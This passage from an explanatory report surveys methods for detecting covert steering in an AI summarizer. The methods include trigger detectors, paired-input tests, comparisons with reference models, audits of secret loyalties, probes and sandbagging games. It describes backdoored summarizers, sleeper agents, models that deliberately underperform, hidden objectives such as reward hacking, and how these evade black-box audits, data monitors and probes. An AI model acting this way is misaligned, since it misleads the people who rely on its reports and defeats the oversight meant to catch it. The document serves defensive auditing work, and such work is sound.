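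ROUGE-1, the usual quality score, would not have helped much either. It measures how closely the words of a summary match those of a human-written one, and it fell from 41.7 to 40.2 when the trigger was present and rose slightly when the trigger was absent. The attack also worked with names as triggers. "Twitter" raised the share of positive summaries to 69.5%, "Mercedes" to 70.1%, and three made-up names to between 62.8% and 69.1%. The name of a supplier too new to have any reputation could therefore be a trigger.

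The steering was heavy and sometimes clumsy. One altered summary described an escaped lion as "badass". In *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, an earlier version of the work, the ordinary summary of a takeover gave Michelin's price as undisclosed, but the positive one put it at £1.5 billion. An ordinary fact-check could catch that. The effect also varied with the material. On one large news collection, the share of positive summaries rose by only 2.5 points. The same classifier defined a "positive" summary for the attack and measured the attack's success, which may have inflated the results.

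Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also built a detector that only needs to submit documents and read the summaries. It works as follows:

1. Make a list of names that might be triggers.
2. Insert each name into a set of test documents, and summarize the documents with and without it.
3. Turn the summaries into embeddings, measure how far each name moves them, and average the distance over all the documents.
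4. Flag any name whose average distance is unusually large.

The last step uses the *median absolute deviation*, or MAD, the median distance of the values from their own median. If a name's average distance is *x* and the median for all names is *M*, then:

anomaly index = (*x* − *M*) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The detector flags a name if its index is above 2.24. Suppose seven names move the summaries by 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.40. The median is 0.23 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.02. The last name is 0.17 from the median, and dividing that by the scaled MAD of 0.0297 gives an index of 5.7. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, its score would be only 2.2, too low to be flagged, because one extreme value inflates the standard deviation.

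The test used three altered models with "Twitter" as the trigger and a list of 40 company names. The detector correctly identified the trigger but also gave "Facebook" a high index, probably because the model treats the two names as similar in meaning. An investigator should therefore expect an alarm to point to a group of related firms, and test each one separately.

The threshold is too low for a long list. If an honest summarizer's distances followed a bell curve, each name's distance would exceed 2.24 about 1.25% of the time. A list of 500 suppliers would then produce about six false alarms, so the threshold needs the same kind of correction as a pooled test. Testing 500 names on 100 documents would also take 50,000 summaries, about as many as the department reads in a year.

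The detector can find a trigger only if it is a name on its list. A purchasing department can start with its list of suppliers, but the trigger might be a product, a manager, or a set of circumstances that involves no name. Embeddings can miss a dropped caveat, so it would be better here to compare how well the summaries cover adverse facts about each name. The rest of the procedure could stay the same. An attacker can try to evade the detector by keeping summaries with the trigger similar to those without it, but in the 2021 trials this also weakened the tilt.

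The main experiments used a model with 140 million parameters, far smaller than the models an office would use now. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a current model.

### Putting a p-value on a pair

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) offers a more careful way to decide whether a change in the input has changed the output. Its method, *distribution-based perturbation analysis*, compares many outputs from each version of the input. The example below uses ten summaries of each version.

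The tester scores the similarity of every pair of the ten original summaries (45 pairs), then compares each original summary with each summary of the altered document in the same way (100 pairs). If the name makes no difference, the two sets of scores should look alike. The gap between them is the effect size, which Rauba and colleagues calculate as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

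To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the tester mixes all 20 summaries, deals them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates it. After *B* shuffles, the p-value is:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large) / (1 + *B*)

If four of 999 shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Shuffling reuses the same summaries, so it takes almost no extra compute. But the number of summaries limits how small the p-value can be. Five summaries of each version allow only 252 different splits, so no valid p-value can fall below about 0.4%. Testing 500 suppliers with Bonferroni's correction requires a p-value of 0.002% or lower. Ten summaries of each version allow 184,756 splits, which is enough.

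In one trial, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. GPT-4's answers did not change significantly when it played a doctor (effect size 0.22) but did when it played a comedian (0.32). Some smaller models gave stranger results. For example, Gemma-2-9B's answers changed significantly for the doctor but not for the comedian. The tester needs the p-value as well as the effect size, because random variation alone can produce a gap as large as GPT-4's 0.22.

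Before comparing summaries, the tester has to replace both supplier names with the same placeholder. Otherwise the method may only detect that one set contains "Harrow" and the other "Calder". Zhou and Tan took a similar precaution by restoring the original names before counting them. The method detects only differences that affect its similarity scores. Rauba and colleagues found changes harder to detect in longer inputs. A significant result doesn't show which supplier benefited.

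The shuffling works with other measures, so a purchasing department could instead use the difference in adverse coverage, which would show the direction of the tilt. The department could also combine many documents by shuffling the summaries within each document and adding up the differences, so that summaries of a long audit would not be compared with summaries of a short delivery note.

Adding a company's name can shift a model's answers in an unexpected direction. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave recent models the same post, either untagged or tagged with the name of an AI company, and measured the probability they assigned to large language models leading to artificial general intelligence by 2035. It used 21,000 answers per model, enough to detect small differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro's probability was about 3.9% lower when the tag named Google, its own maker. A test only for favouritism toward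 the maker would have missed this.

### Matched political questions

Testers can also change the side that a question is about. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 50 pairs of topics from opposite sides of American and Western politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked models to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each topic was, and used five ways of asking, which gave 1,000 matched pairs of requests.

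For *sentiment consistency*, an AI judge reads both answers and decides whether their framing shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For *helpfulness consistency*, it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Despite its name, the second score averages the helpfulness ratings, so a model that is equally unhelpful to both sides scores low. Phan and colleagues use both scores because a model could get a good sentiment score by hedging about everything, or a good helpfulness score by adopting whatever position the user requests.

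| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The score averages a three-point scale, so GPT-5.5's 38.0% does not mean that 62% of its pairs were biased. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, although Phan and colleagues report that other leading models ranked the tested models in the same order.

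In one pair, GPT-5.5 gave a ten-point critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, and instead offered narrower criticisms of laws and extremist movements. Each answer is defensible by itself, because it is reasonable to separate a religion from the conduct of some believers, and also reasonable to give a frank critique to someone who asked for one. No rule fixes how many caveats an answer should contain, so a reader can see the inconsistency only by comparing the two answers. Similarly, "narrowly missed the defect limit" is defensible until the reader sees "breached" used for a rival with the same result.

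These pairs are weaker evidence of favouritism than a changed name. Christianity and Islam have different histories, and Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel are different businesses, so an honest writer might not describe either pair symmetrically. The Harrow test keeps the facts identical, so they can't explain a difference in treatment. The paired requests were also for short essays, which leave a model more freedom than a summary of a fixed document does.

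Telling models to be even-handed made little difference overall. Adding Anthropic's public system prompt on even-handedness raised Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8%, but lowered its helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%. Training worked better. After Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, its consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% on sentiment and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness.

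### Topics that deployed models avoid

Some widely used models already suppress material on particular topics. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that displays its reasoning before it answers, to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. The model openly failed to answer on only 12 (1.9%). On another 72 (about 11%), its reasoning contained keywords from the topic but its answer contained none. Counting refusals would therefore have missed most of the suppression.

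None of 20 harmless comparison topics produced either result. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model that dropped the keywords for 11% of all topics would still drop them for none of 20 topics about one time in ten. But across the whole range of answers, those on sensitive topics also kept significantly fewer of the keywords from the reasoning.

Qiu and colleagues then gave the reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared its answers with the originals. For 52 of the 286 topics about specific events, the word "transparency" appeared only in V3's answer. Words such as "dimension" and "core" were missing from the original answers even more often, which suggests that some of the difference was just writing style.

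The sensitive and harmless topics covered different subjects, so this was not a paired-input test. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer by keeping the request the same and changing only the country. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when a political activity was set in China than when it was set in a foreign democracy or an invented place. The invented place, like the name Calder, is useful because a model has no real history of it to draw on. In Chinese, the models tended to deflect the request instead of refusing it, which a user might not notice.

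American models also treat names differently. A Meta Oversight Board study found that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticizing Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticizing China's leader or Thailand's king, according to the Associated Press article *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026). Bias can be less visible than a refusal. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found that Chinese models' answers to political questions were also shorter and less accurate than other models' answers, and that the gaps narrowed on less sensitive questions.

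None of these studies tested summaries, but a buyer comparing suppliers from several countries could adapt Liu and colleagues' design by changing the country named in an audit of working conditions. If the summaries changed, the buyer would still have to find the source of the bias. Liu and colleagues note that a restriction in a model's weights is present in every copy, while one in the provider's software affects only that provider's service. Their tests can't show which is responsible. For a model with public weights, the buyer could run the same pairs of audits through the provider's service and through a copy on its own computers. A bias that appeared only in the service would point to the provider's software or instructions.

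## Comparing the summarizer with a trusted reference model

A *reference model* is a second model that an organization trusts for independent reasons and compares with its summarizer. A purchasing department can use an authentic copy of the model it approved to check whether its provider is serving that model. To check whether the summarizer treats a supplier more gently than an independent model would, the department needs a model from another source, because a copy would share any bias that the approved model already had.

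### Is the provider serving the approved model?

A language model answers the same request differently each time, so one mismatch between the service and the copy proves nothing. The *rank-based uniformity test*, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, instead measures how typical the served answers are:

1. Send a prompt once to the service and 100 times to the authentic copy, with the same settings.
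2. Score all 101 answers with the copy. At each point in an answer, the copy ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer used, so unusual wording scores high.
3. Calculate the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the served one, breaking ties at random. If 62 score lower, the served answer's rank is 0.62.
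4. Repeat with many prompts and test whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is simply a 101st draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere among the others. If another model wrote the answers, the copy will usually find their wording too surprising or too predictable, and the ranks will bunch together. The *Cramér–von Mises statistic* measures the bunching by comparing the *n* sorted ranks with evenly spaced positions:

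*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r₍ᵢ₎*)²

With four prompts, the evenly spaced positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give a statistic of 0.02, while ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. By chance, the statistic exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time.

A dishonest provider might send only some requests to another model. Zhu and colleagues varied that share from 0 to 100%, using 100 prompts per test, and averaged the test's power over the whole range. On this measure, a test that detected every share above 10% and none below would score 0.9, and a useless test would score 0.05.

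| What the provider secretly used | Average power |
|---|---|
| The same model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each | 0.39–0.64 |
| The same model with its weights compressed to 8 bits each | 0.05–0.13 |
| The same model with a hidden prompt that removes its safeguards | 0.86–0.90 |

The last row is somewhat encouraging because a hidden prompt is also the easiest way to steer a summarizer, but the prompts tested there changed the model's whole manner. An instruction such as "keep remarks about Harrow brief" would leave nearly every answer unchanged. In the running example, at most 5 of 100 randomly chosen documents would concern the favoured supplier, so the department should run a separate test on that supplier's files. Using real documents as prompts also makes it hard for the provider to tell the test from ordinary work.

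Honest providers also complicate the comparison, because they change settings and add default instructions without telling customers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated the rank test to tolerate such differences. The test's power then fell to zero when another model answered 10% of 200 requests. API-TAIL's own method adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, then counts the individual answers that still look out of place. It caught the main substitute models in 33% to 100% of trials, and gave false alarms in at most 6.9% of trials on any of 26 honest services. However, it treats an undisclosed default system prompt as an honest difference, so it suits customers worried about getting a cheaper model better than those worried about steering.

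*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes another approach that, like SLICE, prompts a service for random numbers or strings. When 30% of requests were rerouted to another model, it detected this in 85% of trials, provided the two models were different enough. These prompts contain no supplier names, so the approach would miss a service that switches models only when a request names a supplier.

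The rank test requires the department to run the approved model itself, so it works only for models with public weights. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) requires only a trusted service that reports the probability of each token, such as the model developer's own. One part of the method sends 12 fixed prompts to the suspect service 50 times each and compares the mix of one-token answers with the reference's probabilities, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. If "yes" has a probability of 70% under the reference and the suspect service returns it 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.09, before a correction for sample size. The other part collects 20 long outputs and records how far each one departs from what would be expected under the reference, preserving extreme cases that an average would hide.

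Wu and colleagues tested seven services offering a DeepSeek model. The developer's own service scored almost zero on the average measure, and the other six scored between 0.12 and 0.57. DigitalOcean's service had the second-lowest average of those six but the largest extreme deviations. A summarizer that misbehaves only on certain documents could show the same pattern, though the long outputs would reveal it only if they included the trigger. Wu and colleagues also warn that their test can't show which part of a service changed or whether anyone meant to change it.

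Even a perfect match would not show that the summarizer is free of steering, because the approved model may have been compromised before approval. If someone poisoned its training data, the authentic copy has the same bias as the served model, and the ranks will be uniform.

### Two summarizers on the same documents

The department can check for a bias present from the start by having an independent model summarize the same documents at the same length. Lee and colleagues used disagreements between two summarizers to pick the better summary, but the department can count how many of the disagreements favour each person or group.

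Suppose a coverage check finds the following over 12 weeks. The 6,000 facts in the last column come from suppliers with similar documents.

| Adverse facts | Favoured supplier | Comparable suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Both models keep | 330 | 3,600 |
| Only the summarizer keeps | 48 | 600 |
| Only the reference keeps | 90 | 600 |
| Neither keeps | 132 | 1,200 |
| **Total** | **600** | **6,000** |

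For the favoured supplier, the summarizer keeps 378 facts (63%) and the reference keeps 420 (70%). *McNemar's test* ignores the 462 facts that both models treated alike. If neither model is more inclined than the other to report this supplier's faults, each of the 138 disagreements is equally likely to go either way. With *b* facts that only the reference keeps and *c* that only the summarizer keeps, the test statistic is:

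*χ*² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (90 − 48)² / 138 = 12.8

Chance alone would produce a value above 6.6 only 1% of the time, so this is strong evidence that the models differ. Using the same facts for both models also saves time. At this level of disagreement, with the 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power used earlier, detecting the 7-point tilt takes about 610 facts. If each model summarized different documents, it would take 1,180 facts per model.

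The reference might report more adverse facts about every supplier, so a difference alone does not show favouritism. The last column therefore compares the favoured supplier with comparable ones. Only the reference keeps the adverse fact in 65% of disagreements about the favoured supplier, compared with 50% for the others. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

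These calculations treat facts as independent, but facts from the same document may be correlated. To account for this, the department can repeatedly swap the two models' labels at random, one whole document at a time, and check how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the original.

The result also doesn't show which model is at fault. If the reference model's summaries are unusually negative about the favoured supplier, an uncompromised summarizer will seem to favour that supplier. A reviewer can judge which of the 138 disputed facts belonged in the summary, without knowing which model kept each one.

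### When both models share the tilt

If the reference model had the same 7-point tilt, the disagreements would split evenly and McNemar's test would not detect the tilt. Instead, both models would omit more of the same facts. If they still disagreed on 20% of the facts, as they do for comparable suppliers, both would omit about 162 of the 600 facts, compared with 120 if neither had the tilt.

A reference model similar to the summarizer will disagree with it less often by chance, which is useful when only the summarizer has been compromised. But if the tilt comes from something the two models have in common, the comparison can miss it, and models have a lot in common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33%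 if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

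These studies scored answers and did not measure omissions. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* provides the closest evidence on summaries. It compared which individual claims 13 models kept and found that models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families, so using a reference model from a different family does not guarantee that it will keep different claims.

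### Traits that pass from one model to another

A reference model can also pick up the summarizer's bias if it is trained on the summarizer's output. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes between models through data that appears unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. A teacher model instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators, then train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

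Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, meaning both started from the same weights. Their explanation is that training the student to imitate the teacher's output then pushes the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's, even if the output is only numbers.

Later experiments found exceptions, but transfer through numbers is usually far weaker when the teacher and student have different base models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student with the same base model as its teacher named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, while a student from another model family did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen models.

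*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer under every condition tested. Among students in the small Pythia models whose preference exceeded that of every control model, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. The median increase was 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order.

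Using a different base model gives less protection under other kinds of training. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, a common way to make a small model from a large one, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in passing on traits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites evidence that traits can pass between model families through ordinary text, and more readily than through numbers.

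Nief and colleagues found that the effect often disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training. Most of this research concerns favourite animals, and none of it tested favouritism in summaries. But *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors can also pass between models this way. A department should therefore build its reference from a different base model than the summarizer's, and should not train it on the summarizer's output, even after removing every supplier's name.

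### Why origin matters more than number

Adding more models doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. As with correlated facts from one document, *k* models with an average error correlation of *ρ* provide only about as much evidence as this many unrelated ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

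The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, the department could add any number of models and never have the equivalent of more than 1/0.56, or about 1.8, independent ones. A leading model paired with a small open-weight one had an average correlation of only 0.07, which makes the pair equivalent to 1.9 independent models. The small models were much less accurate, but that is often acceptable for detecting steering, because a reference that drops facts at random doesn't favour anyone. It does add chance disagreements, so the department needs more documents.

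Low correlation on general questions still can't rule out a shared tilt toward one supplier. The department also has to consider where the tilt might have entered, and choose a reference that does not share that source:

| Possible source of the tilt | Suitable reference |
|---|---|
| The provider's instructions or software | The same model, run with the approved instructions |
| Weights altered after approval | A securely stored copy of the approved weights |
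| Weights or training data altered before approval | A model with a different base, developer and training data |
| A reputation that is widespread in public text | People who read the documents |

The third reference is hard to verify, because developers rarely disclose all their training data and may train on other companies' outputs.

### When people are the better reference

Human summaries are the better reference when every available model might have the same fault. For example, the models might all favor a famous supplier because of its good reputation, or they might all tend to drop caveats. The experts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study largely avoided dropping caveats when they summarized medical articles.

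People's mistakes also tend to be less alike than models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That comparison favors people, because the majority of human annotators defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

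If each document contains five adverse facts and takes 20 minutes to read and summarize, having people cover the favoured supplier's 600 facts would take 40 hours, and the comparable suppliers' documents would add to that. The department could instead have people summarize a random sample to check the reference model, and also examine the facts that both models dropped, since comparing the models would not reveal a tilt they share. The readers should work from the originals without seeing the AI summaries or knowing which supplier is under suspicion, and they should have no stake in who wins the orders.

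## Examining the model for hidden behaviour

Detecting the 7-point tilt from everyday summaries takes about 12 weeks, and detecting smaller tilts can take years. If the tilt comes from the model itself, an investigator could instead question the model, search its training data, read its internal activity, or disturb its weights and see what changes. Researchers have tried all of these methods on *model organisms*, which are models they gave a hidden behaviour to test ways of finding it. Most of those behaviours are far easier to notice than a late delivery left out of a summary.

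### Auditing for a secret loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested audits on versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, in three sizes, that were secretly loyal to one politician. The models encouraged users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, but only if the user already held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician. They did this in about 70% of such conversations and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

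Lamerton and Roger gave auditors five levels of knowledge. At each level, they put ten fixed prompts to each model three times with each of five methods. The methods included asking about the loyalty directly, writing the opening words of the model's reply, and letting the model write the user's side of the conversation.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
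|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The same, plus the conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the politician's name | 17% |
| 5 | Both the conditions and the name | Treated separately, as confirmation of a known behaviour |

The 17% is 5 replies out of 30. Knowing the beneficiary helped more than knowing the trigger conditions, though not by much.

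Petri, an AI agent that audits a model by holding whole conversations with it, did no better at the first four levels. At level 5, human reviewers saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the three main models. But they also saw loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of its conversations with the unaltered version of the smallest Qwen model. Without that comparison, an auditor could easily have mistaken an unaltered model for a compromised one.

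Changing which politician the auditor named gave clearer evidence. With the fixed prompts at level 5, the medium-sized model showed the behaviour in 18% of replies when the auditor named the right politician, and in 4% to 8% when the auditor named one of four others. A purchasing department could test each of its suppliers in the same way, but the number of combinations of supplier and condition grows quickly. Testing 500 suppliers under ten possible conditions, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search impractical even for a moderately broad set of possibilities.

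These audits also looked for single replies that were incriminating on their own. A summary that omits one late delivery isn't incriminating, and 20 summaries are far too few to reveal a 7-point difference in coverage. The auditor would have to count omissions over hundreds of facts to detect that difference, which would turn the audit into a paired-input test.

### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They drew 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. These are the results for the conversations it rated 5:

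| Share of training data that was poisoned | Rated 5 | Actually poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The counts are so small that one correct flag out of three is compatible with a true precision from about 6% to 79%. But the pattern makes sense, because every sample had two false alarms while the number of poisoned conversations fell. When 12.5% of conversations are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains 12 or 13 poisoned ones on average, so the monitor gave its top rating to about 40% of them. If it kept that detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, its precision would fall to about 2% when one conversation in a thousand was poisoned.

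Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable when the conversation encourages terrorism, but it would not work for a training summary that leaves out a complaint, because honest summaries leave out complaints too. A developer could group its training summaries by company and compare how many adverse facts each group's summaries keep, as in a pooled test. Even that would miss a preference passed on by subliminal learning, and Lamerton and Roger warn that such methods might evade data monitoring entirely.

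Customers can rarely see a rented model's training data, but a company that has fine-tuned its own summarizer on past summaries can at least check those summaries.

### Searching for an unknown behaviour

An auditor may not know what kind of behaviour to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test this kind of search. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess it. Two of the behaviours resemble steering: a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and a tendency to summarize information in self-promoting ways.

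An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. An AI judge counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
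| Chat, plus a change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The honesty tool hurt the agent's investigations because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. Tools that examine a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it on those with the strongest training against confession. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in only 22.2% of investigations of the models that were hardest to audit.

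The agent reliably found self-promotion through ordinary chat, because it appeared in ordinary replies. This is mildly encouraging for detecting a summarizer that favours one party everywhere. A narrower behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this through chat, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. But when the models had to write users' messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. A purchasing department could ask its summarizer to invent supplier documents and see whether one firm keeps appearing, although a famous firm might appear often for innocent reasons.

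These success rates have no matching false-alarm rate, because every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour. Allowing ten guesses also makes the task easier than a real audit, where ten suspicions about an honest summarizer would be little help to a purchasing manager.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence that auditing would catch a summarizer designed to go unnoticed.

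In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in the scoring system used to train it. Lamerton and Roger recount that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, could recover the objective, but direct questioning never did under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders require access to the model's internals, which a customer renting a model doesn't have. The teams were also looking for a goal they could recognize, and a summarizer that mentions 63% of one firm's faults instead of 70% may have no comparable goal to find.

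### Reading internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* combines those numbers into one score that separates two kinds of text. The simplest version uses the average activations for each kind:

*u* = average *h*(*x*) over "yes" examples − average *h*(*x*) over "no" examples

score(*x*) = *u* · *h*(*x*)

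*h*(*x*) is the list of activations at the last token of the text *x*. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the average list was (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no". Then *u* is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). A new text with activations (4, 1) scores 8 − 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the first is much closer to "yes" on the probe's scale.

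In 2024, Anthropic used probes like this on its trigger-activated sleeper agents. The examples used to build the probes could be as simple as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. Although these examples contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, the probes almost perfectly distinguished prompts that would set off the behaviour from prompts that would not, with an AUROC above 0.99. They worked across several base models, triggers and types of bad behaviour.

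Anthropic's explanation was that the activations contained a prominent signal of whether the model was about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, points out that a probe can detect that information is present without showing what causes the behaviour. This matters when the trigger is a supplier's name, because even an honest summarizer's activations will differ when a document is about that supplier. A probe that reacts to documents about Harrow may therefore have learned only to recognize Harrow.

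The sleeper agents also switched between very different behaviours, such as answering normally and insulting the user. A summarizer that became only slightly less likely to mention a complaint might not produce a comparable signal. An investigator could average probe scores over many documents, but would then need to know how the scores vary with document type and length, as with an AI judge's verdicts.

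Later research has tried to make probes work beyond their training examples. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tested whether probes trained on simple examples of honesty and deception could catch a model concealing insider trading or deliberately failing safety tests. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) notes that probes that seem to work well on material like their training data are sometimes unreliable on other material, apparently because they pick up irrelevant cues. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transferred better between sets of deception and sycophancy examples when restricted to the activation patterns that distinguish harmful characters from others. None of these examples involved favouritism in a summary.

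Probes also normally need retraining when the model changes. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tried to move them between models using only unlabelled text, but performance fell on sycophantic behaviour and on malicious instructions hidden in long documents. It also fell when attackers adapted to the probe. A department whose supplier updates the summarizer several times a year would have to rebuild and retest its probe each time.

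More complex probes might not solve the problem. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that no efficient probe can do better than guessing on new inputs if the trigger behaves like a *pseudorandom function*, a rule whose results look random to anyone without its secret key. This is a worst case. A supplier's name is a much simpler trigger, and according to the paper, complex probes may detect such triggers where simple probes fail.

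### Tests for deliberate underperformance

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance by a model, especially in a test. A summarizer that could report 70% of a supplier's faults but reports 63% is underperforming in a similar way. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to establish because an auditor may not know what the model can do. A purchasing department can get some idea of what the summarizer can do from the share of faults it reports for comparable suppliers.

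The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran games to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe the main game, in which auditors examined five models. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. These were their stated probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

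| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They initially recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment, because its deliberate mistakes looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes. Yew was a copy of the small model they used as a trusted reference, yet they found it suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. The scoring rules rewarded confident answers, so the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities.

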